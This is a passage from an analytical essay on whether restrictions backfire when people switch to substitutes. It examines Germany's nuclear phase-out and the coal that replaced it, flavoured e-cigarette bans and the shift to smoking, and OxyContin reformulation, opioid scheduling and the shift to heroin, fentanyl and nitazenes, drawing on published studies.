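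The switch to coal is better established than the size of the health effect. The birth-weight result depends on a single county, so anything else that changed there in those months could distort it. The result is also at least twice as large as epidemiological studies of particle pollution would predict. A severe drought in 1985 cut the TVA's hydroelectric output, which could also have increased coal generation, though Severnini adjusted for rainfall and temperature.

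The study also does not show that the TVA should have kept the reactors running. Inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry between 1981 and 1984, and an outside review concluded that operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. The accident risk was probably much higher than at a typical German reactor. The closures were also temporary, so a few years of extra coal pollution gave the TVA time to fix the plants. Severnini's model, like Luo and Jenkins's, supports limiting pollution from the coal plants too.

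In Japan, some of the harm came from people using less electricity. After the Fukushima accident, the country shut down its reactors and replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. Households cut back, and more people died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that higher prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of the population. At the same rate, the national total would be about 4,600. These figures exclude any deaths from dirtier air.

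Neidell and colleagues concluded that the shutdown had probably killed more people than the accident. But closing other reactors could not undo an accident that had already happened, so to judge whether the shutdown was a mistake, we need to compare the deaths it caused with the future accidents it might have prevented.

### How likely would an accident have to be?

We can make that comparison for Germany. Let *C* be the yearly social cost of the exit, *W* the yearly saving on nuclear waste and *L* the cost of a major accident. The exit breaks even when the yearly probability of an accident at the closed reactors is:

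*p* = (*C* − *W*) / *L*

Germany already has decades of waste to store, so closing reactors avoids only the cost of adding to it. Setting *W* to zero makes the required probability slightly too high. With *C* between €3 billion and €8 billion, the results are:

| Cost of a major accident | Break-even probability per year | Equivalent to one accident every |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | 1.5% to 4% | 25 to 67 years |
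| €1 trillion | 0.3% to 0.8% | 125 to 333 years |
| €5 trillion | 0.06% to 0.16% | 625 to 1,667 years |

The figure in the first row is somewhat above the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for cleaning up Fukushima and compensating its victims. The other two figures are hypothetical, but a German accident could well cost more than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the fallout over the ocean.

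By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radioactivity, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. As a rough estimate based on that rate, the ten of 17 reactors that Germany had closed by the end of 2017 would together have a major accident about once in 725 years, or a 0.14% chance each year. The phase-out would then break even only if an accident cost between €2.2 trillion and €5.8 trillion. Germany's economic output in 2019 was about €3.5 trillion.

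The historical accident rate is probably too high for German reactors. Chernobyl's design lacked a strong containment building, and no tsunami could reach the German plants. But two accidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. This conclusion looks right for an accident on the scale of Fukushima but is less secure for one that costs several trillion euros.

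The case against the exit is stronger if we count only deaths. If coal pollution killed 1,100 people a year, an accident every 725 years would have to kill about 800,000 to match it. If coal pollution killed a quarter as many, the accident would still have to kill about 200,000. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues weaken a good argument by claiming that their estimate of 19,200 deaths is about five times the most pessimistic estimate for Chernobyl. That implies a Chernobyl toll of roughly 4,000, but in 2006 the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues projected about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, and some estimates are higher.

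In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the exit. Deschenes suggests that people may lack information about the costs, since a nuclear accident is easy to picture but nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Some may simply think that losing a whole region at once is worse than the same damage spread over many years. If an accident would cost €1 trillion and accidents happen at the historical rate, the expected loss is €1.4 billion a year. To justify the exit, a supporter would then have to give each euro of catastrophic loss the same weight as two to six euros of ordinary loss. That isn't outlandish, since people routinely pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. If an accident would cost €200 billion, the weight would have to be 11 to 29, which is much harder to defend.

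On the evidence up to 2019, Germany's nuclear phase-out probably backfired. Someone could reasonably disagree if they expected a nuclear accident to cost trillions or gave extra weight to catastrophes, but it would be hard to argue that coal did little harm.

### Bringing reactors back

In June 2026, a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts told the German government that restarting reactors was technically feasible and sensible (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). A news.de commentary, *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, discussed a study suggesting that nuclear power could return quickly, perhaps within four years, but the commentary argued that the costs would outweigh the benefits.

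The estimates for the 2010s can't show whether Germany should restart its reactors. They measure the harm from closing working reactors when coal was the main replacement. A restart would require spending on plants that owners have begun to dismantle, and its benefit would depend on what the reactors displaced once they were running. If Germany keeps to its 2038 deadline for ending coal power, a reactor that returned in 2030 could displace German coal for eight years at most.

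## Limits on flavoured e-cigarettes and cigarette sales

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine and flavourings, into a vapour that the user inhales. The share of American teenagers who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 27.5% in 2019, while the share who smoked fell from 16% to under 6%, according to Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*. Nearly nine in ten young vapers use flavours such as fruit, sweets or mint, so states and cities began to ban flavoured e-cigarettes or confine them to specialist shops. Most of them left cigarettes alone, although smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year. (Congress had banned flavoured cigarettes in 2009, but exempted menthol.)

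Researchers can measure the effects of these restrictions unusually well. More than 385 American localities and seven states have restricted flavoured e-cigarettes at various times since 2016, while most states have not, so researchers can make many more comparisons than Germany's single nuclear exit allows. Retail scanner data and national surveys cover both e-cigarettes and cigarettes. However, the effects of the state rules are harder to isolate because most took effect between late 2019 and mid-2020, just after an outbreak of lung injuries had raised fears about vaping and just as the pandemic began.

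### What happened to sales

Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, used retail sales data from January 2018 to March 2023 to estimate how sales in a state changed as more of its residents came under a flavour restriction. The data came from the checkouts of convenience stores, supermarkets, drug stores, discount stores and petrol stations. In an early draft, they counted 15 state and 279 local restrictions that took effect in those years, according to Reason's *Sales Data Indicate That Restrictions on Flavored Vaping Products Encourage Smoking*.

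E-cigarette sales fell by about 67%, according to *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products* (Davis, Friedman and Pesko, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors. But people bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes for every 0.7-millilitre pod (a small cartridge of e-cigarette liquid) that went unsold because of the rules. Most of the increase was in non-menthol cigarettes, and it included brands popular with underage smokers.

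The estimate was 15 cigarettes in the first draft, in 2023, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reported, and 12 in the January 2024 draft. The published range includes both numbers. The estimate probably changed because it depends on the choice of statistical model. The revisions didn't change its direction.

### A pod and a pack

The diversion share depends on how many cigarettes a pod replaces. If a pod replaces a pack of 20, then 12 extra cigarettes per pod is a diversion share of 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. The break-even share is the harm of vaping as a fraction of the harm of smoking, so the restriction backfires unless vaping is at least 60% as harmful as smoking. With the published range of 11 to 15 extra cigarettes, the threshold is 55% to 75%.

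Few experts think vaping is as harmful as smoking. *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes* (Allcott and Rafkin, 2022) surveyed tobacco researchers about vaping's effect on healthy life expectancy. The average answer was 37% of the effect of smoking, and the median was 25%. In 2013, an expert panel had put the harm of vaping at no more than 5% of the harm of smoking.

| Harm of vaping relative to smoking | Harm avoided per unsold pod, in cigarettes | Net change in harm with 12 extra cigarettes |
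|---|---|---|
| 5% (upper limit, 2013 panel) | 1 | +11 |
| 25% (median, 2020 survey) | 5 | +7 |
| 37% (average, 2020 survey) | 7.4 | +4.6 |
| 60% (break-even) | 12 | 0 |

The weakest assumption is that a pod replaces exactly one pack. A full-strength American pod holds about 40 milligrams of nicotine. Davis and colleagues assume that vapers absorb 20% to 80% of the nicotine in the liquid and that smokers absorb 1 to 2 milligrams per cigarette, so a pod could deliver as much nicotine as 4 to 32 cigarettes. At 32, the diversion share falls to 0.38, almost exactly the experts' average estimate of the relative harm of vaping, and the restriction does roughly as much harm as good.

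The table also assumes that harm rises in proportion to the number of cigarettes, but the first few cigarettes a day do a disproportionate share of the damage to the heart. Twelve cigarettes therefore do more harm to someone who would otherwise not have smoked than to a heavy smoker who adds them to a daily pack.

Checkout data also omit sales by vape shops, websites and illegal sellers. If some vapers switched to those sellers, vaping fell by less than the data suggest, and each pod actually given up came with more than 12 extra cigarettes, which is a worse result for the restriction. Untracked cigarette sales could change the estimate in either direction.

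### Who switches

Surveys avoid the problem of pods and packs by counting people. *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used answers from 376,963 Americans aged 18 to 29 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with trends in other states, state restrictions cut daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and raised daily smoking by 2.2 points. That is about 61 more daily smokers for every 100 fewer daily vapers, a diversion share of 0.61. Weighting the answers to match the population raised the share to 0.88.

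Both figures are well above the experts' 0.25 and 0.37, so by this measure the restrictions backfired among young adults. But the margins of error are wide. If vaping actually fell by 5 points (the top of its range) and smoking rose by 1 point (the bottom of its range), the diversion share would be only 0.2.

The effect on high-school students is much less clear. Cotti and colleagues found that restrictions cut frequent and daily vaping among them by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, but had little effect on whether they vaped at all. Most teenage vapers got their e-cigarettes from friends or other sources outside shops. The estimated rise in smoking was 0.7 to 1.9 points, and in most versions of the analysis it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rise was clearer among 18- to 20-year-olds, at about 2.5 points.

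*State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), used the same kinds of survey over a longer period. Smoking among high-school students was 1.8 percentage points above the expected level in 2021, but by 2023 the gap had shrunk to 0.6 points and was not statistically significant. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the gap was still 3.2 points in 2023. Neither this study nor *Comprehensive E-cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use*, by Saffer, Ozdogan and colleagues, found a statistically significant change in smoking among people aged 25 and over.

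### Did smoking really rise?

Smoking fell almost everywhere in these years, so a "rise" means that it fell more slowly than expected. This matters because smoking was already rarer in the states that adopted restrictions. Cheng and colleagues report these averages for 18- to 24-year-olds:

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, states with restrictions | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Smoking, other states | 12.1% | 6.3% |
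| Vaping, states with restrictions | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| Vaping, other states | 17.0% | 20.4% |

These studies assume that, without the restrictions, each rate would have changed by the same number of percentage points in both groups. On that assumption, the restrictions raised smoking by 2.9 points and cut vaping by 4.4, for a diversion share of 0.66. If each rate would instead have changed by the same proportion in both groups, smoking in the restricting states would have fallen to about 3.5% without the restrictions. The restrictions then added only 0.3 points, and the diversion share is about 0.08. The same four pairs of numbers are therefore consistent with either a backfire or minor leakage, depending on which assumption is used.

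Two findings by Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre support the percentage-point version. On that measure, smoking had moved in parallel in states with and without the rules before the rules took effect, and the results were similar when the ten states where smoking had been most common were dropped. The whole rise is therefore less likely to be an artefact, though low smoking rates do have less room to fall.

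Davis and colleagues provide another check by comparing proportional changes in cigarette sales across Canadian provinces. Their study, which first appeared in November 2025, covers July 2018 to June 2023. Some provinces banned flavoured e-cigarettes, while others confined them to adult-only vape shops. Monthly cigarette sales per person fell by 42% in provinces without restrictions and by 32% in provinces with them. After adjusting for taxes, the pandemic and other differences, Davis and colleagues estimated that the restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. The think tank Reason Foundation headlined its commentary "Canada banned flavored vapes. Cigarette sales surged", but this is misleading because sales fell in both groups.

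The Canadian evidence also has problems. The main cigarette analysis covers only nine provinces, and there were some signs that their sales were already diverging before the restrictions. A method that matched the earlier trends more closely gave a larger rise in cigarette sales, of 21.5%. The vaping data come from convenience stores and petrol stations that make about 7% of the country's e-cigarette sales. Flavoured products almost vanished from these shops, but sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured ones more than doubled, and the overall fall of 29.5% in e-cigarette sales was not statistically significant.

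Davis and colleagues also estimated that the restrictions cut the nicotine Canadians absorbed from vaping by 2.7 to 10.6 milligrams per person per month and raised the amount they absorbed from cigarettes by 5.5 to 11 milligrams. If so, smoking replaced at least half of the lost nicotine, and perhaps all of it.

The estimate implies 5.5 extra cigarettes a month for every person in the affected provinces, which looks high next to the American surveys. If daily smoking among Canadians aged 18 to 29, about a sixth of the population, had risen by the same 2.2 points as in the United States, and each extra smoker had ten cigarettes a day, sales would have risen by only about one cigarette per person per month. Either older adults smoked more too, or the sales estimate is too large. Cheng and colleagues' margin of error for people over 25 includes a rise of up to 2 points, so the surveys don't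 rule out the first explanation.

Other researchers have found little or no substitution. Allcott and Rafkin found that among groups of Americans who took up vaping in large numbers, smoking continued on its earlier trend after e-cigarettes arrived. If vaping never drew many people away from cigarettes, restricting it shouldn't send many back. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of adults aged 18 to 59 that linked restrictions to less vaping and less smoking. In *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery systems*, Cadham, Liber and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence up to May 2022 and found two studies in which cigarette sales rose and one in which they fell.

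Funding is another source of suspicion and a reason to check the results. Two of the researchers on the Cotti study acknowledged a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, which the tobacco company Philip Morris International had funded until 2023. Teams with different backers have since checked the results. Cheng and colleagues, most of them at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard, also found more smoking among young adults, and public health agencies paid for the Canadian study.

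In their first few years, the restrictions probably backfired among young adults. This conclusion assumes that the percentage-point comparison is more accurate than the proportional one, and that vaping is less than about 60% as harmful as smoking. The evidence on teenagers is too weak to tell whether the restrictions backfired, and for older adults it mostly shows no effect.

### People who never start

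A restriction may do more good later, as new generations grow up without flavoured e-cigarettes. *State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how many people started vaping. According to a summary of its results in the review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* (2026), bans cut the rate among 18- to 24-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, from 10.9%. The rate among adolescents, whom the bans were mainly meant to protect, did not change significantly.

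When flavoured pods disappear, people who already depend on nicotine have a much stronger reason to take up cigarettes than people who have never vaped. Diversion to cigarettes could therefore fall over time, as it may have among the high-school students in Cheng and colleagues' data.

How much this matters depends on how harmful vaping is compared with smoking. Suppose a restriction prevents the same amount of vaping every year, and the diversion share is 0.61 for five years and 0.2 after that. If vaping is 37% as harmful as smoking, later gains offset the early harm about 12 years after the restriction begins. At 25%, this takes about 41 years, and at 5% it never happens. Nobody has data on state restrictions over such periods, and vaping products may well change long before then.

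### Restricting cigarettes as well

One remedy is to restrict the older product at the same time, as Luo and Jenkins found with limits on coal and gas plants. Massachusetts did this in June 2020, when it extended its flavour ban to menthol cigarettes. *Spatial Analysis of Changes in Cigarette Sales in Massachusetts and Bordering States* (Asare, Majmundar and colleagues, 2022) found that cigarette sales in the state fell. Some smokers may have bought cigarettes in nearby states instead. *Impact of Massachusetts law prohibiting flavored tobacco products sales* cites a state report that cigarette tax revenue rose in some of those states, but also a study that found tobacco sales fell in most of them.

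New Jersey banned flavoured e-cigarettes but left other flavoured tobacco on sale. Satchell, Diaz and colleagues found in *The impact of two state-level approaches* (2022) that sales of one group of flavoured cigars nearly quintupled there, while the same group almost disappeared in Massachusetts.

Banning menthol cigarettes may reduce switching from e-cigarettes to smoking, but it doesn't end it, because ordinary cigarettes remain on sale. These made up most of the extra sales in the American retail data. Canada had banned menthol cigarettes nationwide before the provinces restricted e-cigarettes, yet Davis and colleagues still found substitution. Cheng and colleagues found more smoking than expected among young people in every state they studied, including Massachusetts, which had also banned menthol cigarettes.

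Banning menthol cigarettes while leaving flavoured e-cigarettes available might reduce smoking more than banning flavours in both. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* describes an experiment in which Buckell and colleagues asked 2,031 adult smokers and recent quitters which products they would choose under different rules. Banning flavours in both products raised the number choosing cigarettes by 6%. Banning only menthol cigarettes cut it by 12%, as some people chose e-cigarettes and others chose nothing. These were hypothetical choices by adults, so they don't show how many teenagers would start vaping.

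Evidence from menthol bans is fairly encouraging. About a quarter of menthol smokers quit after the bans, and illicit buying did not rise in Canada, the European Union or Britain, according to *Menthol cigarette alternative products*. But another quarter kept smoking menthol, partly by using accessories that add the flavour to plain cigarettes.

Maryland's narrower restriction covered disposable and cartridge e-cigarettes, which are popular with teenagers, but exempted menthol and the refillable devices that many adults prefer. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre found that vaping and smoking fell among people aged 18 to 29. But Cheng and colleagues found more smoking than expected among Marylanders aged 18 to 24, so the exemptions may not have prevented substitution.

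In their first draft, Friedman, Liber and colleagues raised the idea of regulating each product in proportion to its risk (Medical Xpress, 2023). Shops could then sell e-cigarettes in more flavours than cigarettes. This would trade some additional vaping for less smoking. If vaping is 37% as harmful as smoking, as the experts estimated on average, the policy would reduce total harm as long as it added fewer than 2.7 vapers for each smoker it prevented.

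## Opioid controls, heroin and new synthetic drugs

Opioids relieve pain, but in large doses they can stop breathing. Doctors prescribe some, including oxycodone. Heroin is an older opioid that is illegal in the United States. In 1996 Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a pill that held up to 80 milligrams of oxycodone and released it over 12 hours. Crushing the pill released the whole dose at once, and OxyContin became one of the most widely misused drugs in the country.

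In August 2010, Purdue replaced the original OxyContin with a version that turned gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the pill whole got the same relief at the same price, so the change mostly restricted misuse. It also gave researchers an unusually clear test of how users respond to a restriction. In most drug crackdowns, other suppliers step in, which makes it hard to separate their response from that of users. But only Purdue made OxyContin, so people who wanted the old pill had to find something else once pharmacies ran out.

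### What OxyContin users switched to

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by the share of people who had misused OxyContin before its 2010 reformulation, which ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Misuse then fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common, and rose slightly where it had been rarest. Heroin death rates were similar in high-misuse and low-misuse states before 2010, but afterwards rose much faster in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point fall in OxyContin misuse came with 3.1 more heroin deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2013. The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013, and the researchers estimate it would have risen by only 21% without the new pill.

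In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested each month from 2009 to 2011 as a possible turning point in heroin deaths. The best fit was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. Oxycodone shipments stopped growing in the same quarter. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tracked showed a significant downturn then, which makes a general change in prescribing an unlikely cause.

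Neither study found that the new pill reduced total deaths. Evans and colleagues concluded that each prescription-opioid death prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses showed slight increases but were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The break-even test suggests that the result should have been worse. Evans and colleagues estimated that 0.15% of people who use pain pills recreationally die of an overdose each year, against 0.5% of heroin users, which gives a break-even share of 0.3. The diversion share looks about twice as high. A one-point fall in misuse is 1,000 people per 100,000. At a death rate of 0.5%, 3.1 extra deaths imply 620 extra heroin users, so the share is about 0.62. A small survey that Alpert and colleagues cite also suggests a high diversion share. Of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, a third had replaced it with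 other drugs, and 70% of that group had switched to heroin. Only 3% of those surveyed had stopped using drugs altogether.

The most likely reason for the mismatch is that people who crushed and injected OxyContin were already at much higher risk than the average person who misuses pain pills. Switching to heroin would then have added less risk for them than the averages imply. A modest backfire could also be too small to detect in noisy data.

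### Was heroin spreading anyway?

Some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause. Compton, Jones and Baldwin argued in a 2016 review that people were already moving from pills to heroin before officials tightened the rules on prescribing. *Exploration of the Complex Interrelationship Between Nonmedical Use of Prescription Opioids* (Tetrault, 2016) summarises their case and adds that only a small share of pill users seem to switch to heroin. Heroin had also become much cheaper. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* cites an estimate that a gram of pure heroin cost $1,368 in 1993 and $688 in 2008, adjusted for inflation.

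The 2015 report *Vital Signs*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), raised a further objection. It cites an analysis of 28 states from 2010 to 2012, which found that heroin deaths did not rise more in states where prescription-opioid deaths fell. But this comparison could easily miss the effect of the new pill. Prescription-opioid deaths had been growing fastest in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, so they might not have fallen there even if the new pill slowed their growth.

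Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had risen slowly since 2007, but point out that a gradual trend doesn't explain a sharp break in 2010. They also found that heroin prices had not fallen more in states with more OxyContin misuse.

Cheap heroin probably determined how many people switched. Evans and colleagues divided states by their earlier oxycodone supply and heroin death rates. Growth in combined opioid and heroin deaths slowed after the change in states with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin, but not in states with plenty of both. The same pill therefore seems to have helped only where users could not easily find a heroin dealer.

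Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids to almost anyone, may also have pushed some people to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that the crackdown accounts for at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in the states whose residents used the clinics.

### The long run

In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the same states to 2017 and found that deaths had not fallen as supporters of the new pill might have hoped. Heroin deaths kept growing faster in the high-misuse states until 2016. From 2013, deaths from fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, also grew faster in those states. The number of people entering opioid treatment for the first time did not fall relative to other states, as might be expected if the new pill had led fewer people to start misusing opioids.

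They argue that former pill users enlarged the illegal market, which gave suppliers a reason to stretch heroin with fentanyl. Fentanyl then reached people who had never used OxyContin. Cocaine deaths also rose faster in the high-misuse states, but only deaths that involved synthetic opioids as well.

Powell and Pacula estimate that the new pill raised the national overdose rate by 1.7 deaths per 100,000 people in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017. The 2017 increase equals nearly 38,000 deaths that year, and it made the overdose rate more than double what they predict without the new pill. This would be a very large backfire, but the estimate is much less certain than the early rise in heroin deaths. It requires extrapolating to a country with no OxyContin misuse, and no state was close to that. Fentanyl also spread first in the eastern states, where dealers sold heroin as a white powder that was easy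 to mix with fentanyl. If OxyContin misuse was also more common in those states, the estimate would include some deaths from fentanyl's spread that the pill didn't cause. Powell and Pacula show that misuse varied a lot even between neighbouring states, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Scheduling

Governments more often restrict drugs by law than by redesign. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I covers drugs with a high risk of abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Schedule II covers risky drugs that doctors may prescribe, such as oxycodone, but pharmacies can't refill those prescriptions. The rules get looser from Schedule III to Schedule V.

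In October 2014 the DEA moved common painkillers containing hydrocodone, another opioid, from Schedule III to Schedule II. Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) found that pharmacies filled 26 million (22%) fewer hydrocodone prescriptions in the following year, mostly because patients could no longer get refills. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by about 5%. Hydrocodone products had made up roughly half of the opioid market, so other opioids replaced perhaps a fifth of the lost prescriptions.

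Some buyers turned to illegal sellers. Martin and colleagues (2018) estimated that prescription opioids made up 13.7% of American drug sales on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet, by mid-2016, and would have made up 6.7% if hydrocodone had stayed in Schedule III. Buyers also shifted towards fentanyl. Dark-web sales were a small part of the illegal market, so the study shows that some people switched but not how many.

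Scheduling has a different weakness for drugs made in illegal laboratories. A law that bans a molecule by name doesn't ban a slightly different molecule with the same effect, so chemists can change one part of the structure and sell the result until officials identify and ban it too. A 1986 US law lets prosecutors treat close copies of banned drugs as illegal, but they have to prove the similarity in court in each case.

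Class-wide control is meant to stop suppliers from avoiding bans by making new variants of a drug. It bans every variant of a core chemical structure within set limits, including ones that nobody has made. The DEA did this for fentanyl with a temporary order in February 2018. The US Government Accountability Office later reported that police and customs encounters with the newly covered variants fell by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. The order probably caused some of this decline, but suppliers also had less need for variants once Mexican groups were making ordinary fentanyl cheaply.

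The HALT Fentanyl Act, which President Trump signed on July 16, 2025, made the class-wide control permanent. It also set long minimum prison sentences for trafficking the variants and simplified some rules for researchers who study them. Critics objected that a class defined by chemical structure can include harmless compounds and potential medicines. The Act probably did not change the number of deaths much, because the temporary order was already in force and ordinary fentanyl, which causes most of the deaths, had been controlled for decades.

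### From fentanyl to nitazenes

China, the main source of fentanyl sold to Americans by post, banned fentanyl variants one at a time until May 2019, when it banned the whole class. Direct shipments to the United States dropped sharply. But Chinese companies could still sell precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, and Mexican trafficking groups took over much of the production. US deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 71,000 in 2021. The ban clearly didn't cut off the supply, but the rise in deaths doesn't prove that the ban backfired, because the pandemic contributed to it.

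Producers also switched chemicals in response to precursor controls. The United Nations put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, and as producers moved to other starting chemicals, it added three more in 2022 and two more in 2024.

Nitazenes began to appear in Europe and North America around 2019. They are a separate family of opioids, so the fentanyl bans did not cover them. Some are several times as strong as fentanyl. After the DEA moved to ban one nitazene, isotonitazene, in 2020, laboratories found less of it and more brorphine, an opioid from another family. When the DEA acted against brorphine, a second nitazene took its place. China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025.

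In Estonia, fentanyl replaced heroin during a heroin shortage in the early 2000s. Police broke up the main fentanyl networks in 2017, and overdose deaths fell by more than half. Deaths stayed low for several years, then rose again as nitazenes arrived. By 2023, nitazenes were found in about half of drug deaths. The crackdown still saved lives before nitazenes took hold, so a new substitute doesn't always cancel the earlier benefit.

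OxyContin users moved to heroin, an older drug with well-known risks, whereas scheduling has mostly pushed suppliers to drugs that were new to the market, even though chemists first made nitazenes in the 1950s and fentanyl around 1960. This makes it harder to predict whether scheduling will backfire. An official in 2010 could have used the death rate among heroin users to estimate a rough break-even share, but nobody knows which drug will replace a synthetic opioid banned today or how deadly it will be.

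### The iron law of prohibition

Is there a reason to expect the replacement to be stronger? In 1986 Richard Cowan, a campaigner for the legalisation of cannabis, proposed what he called the iron law of prohibition, which holds that tougher enforcement leads to more potent drugs. The usual explanation is that smuggling costs depend on bulk. If a drug costs *c* per gram to make and *s* per gram to smuggle, and each gram holds *n* doses, then:

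cost per dose = (*c* + *s*) / *n*

Suppose a gram of a weak drug costs $1 to make and contains 10 doses, while a gram of a strong one costs $10 and contains 50. With no smuggling cost, the weak drug is cheaper, at 10 cents a dose against 20. If smuggling adds $20 a gram, the weak drug costs $2.10 a dose and the strong one 60 cents. Sellers have good reason to switch to the strong drug even if their customers would prefer the weak one. The standard example is alcohol under American Prohibition, when bootleggers favoured spirits over beer.

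The "iron law of prohibition" holds that enforcement pushes drug markets towards stronger products. The mechanism makes sense, but "law" is too strong a word for it. The United States banned heroin in 1924, and illicit fentanyl caused several local outbreaks from 1979 onwards, yet fentanyl didn't take over the American market until after 2013. Enforcement alone can't explain that timing. Legal markets can also move towards stronger products. OxyContin, a legal product, contained up to eight times as much oxycodone as the strongest Percocet, an older brand.

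Greater potency doesn't necessarily mean greater total harm. Economists estimate that Americans drank much less alcohol in the first years of Prohibition than before it, even though spirits made up a larger share of what they drank. The iron law predicts a higher *H*, the harm per unit of the substitute, but whether a restriction backfires also depends on how many people switch.

### Why deaths fell after 2023

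The recent fall in American overdose deaths is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a strict version of the iron law. According to NPR's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026), deaths have fallen for at least 39 months in a row and are about 41.5% below their peak, the lowest level in roughly a decade. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reported that deaths fell 12% in the year to March 2026, though they rose in 430 counties.

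Vangelov, Reuter, Caulkins and colleagues argue in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026) that fentanyl became scarce. US deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and had fallen by more than a third by the end of 2024. Deaths in Canada began to fall at about the same time, which is difficult to attribute to American policing or health care. The researchers combined US and Canadian government data with drug users' discussions on Reddit, and they suggest that tighter Chinese control of precursors may have caused the shortage. Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) reports that fentanyl became weaker as well as harder to find.

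If this is right, pressure on supply made the drug less potent, at least for a while, which is the reverse of what the iron law predicts. However, the CDC counted 238 deaths involving carfentanil, a far stronger relative of fentanyl, in the first half of 2024, up from 29 in the first half of 2023. This increase was tiny compared with the fall in fentanyl deaths.

The case for China's role is weaker than the case for a shortage. China agreed to curb precursor shipments in November 2023, months after deaths began to fall, and its formal controls on three more precursors took effect only in September 2024. Earlier, less public action by Chinese officials could have started the decline, but that is hard to verify.

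Other researchers give more weight to health measures. Nabarun Dasgupta, who studies street drugs at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that deaths had begun to fall in some regions and groups as early as 2021, which a shortage in 2023 can't explain. Dasgupta and other experts credit wider access to health care and to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, as well as the deal with China. A Cato Institute commentary argues that no single factor explains the decline, though a temporary shortage may have contributed. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* mentions the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died.

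A large federal trial offers little support for the health explanation. Researchers randomly assigned 67 communities in four states to expand naloxone and treatment either immediately or later, and found no significant difference in opioid deaths. But the first group had started only 38% of its planned measures when researchers began the year-long count of deaths, so the trial is weak evidence of what a full programme would achieve.

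The shortage probably explains much of the sudden national fall in deaths, but other causes must explain why deaths fell earlier in some places. Caulkins says in an Inter-American Dialogue article (2026) that seizing a shipment rarely hurts traffickers because they can usually replace it. A shortage of precursors is harder to overcome if producers have no other starting chemicals ready.

### Supplying a safer substitute

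People who lose access to one opioid are less likely to turn to a dealer if they can easily get a safer one. Methadone and buprenorphine are long-acting opioids that, at the right dose, prevent withdrawal without causing a strong high. Buprenorphine's effect on breathing also levels off as the dose rises, which makes a fatal overdose less likely.

Sordo and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of people treated for opioid dependence. The overdose death rate was 2.6 per 1,000 people a year during methadone treatment and 12.7 after people left it. For buprenorphine, the rates were 1.4 during treatment and 4.6 after. Some of the difference is probably because people whose lives are going badly are more likely to drop out. However, France let family doctors prescribe buprenorphine from 1995, and by 1999 overdose deaths across the whole country had fallen by about four fifths.

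When Purdue reformulated OxyContin, American rules made the safer drugs, buprenorphine and methadone, much harder to get than heroin. A doctor needed a federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine and could treat at most 100 patients with it, while methadone patients had to attend licensed clinics, often daily. Evans and colleagues describe heroin networks that took orders by phone and sent a driver to meet the customer.

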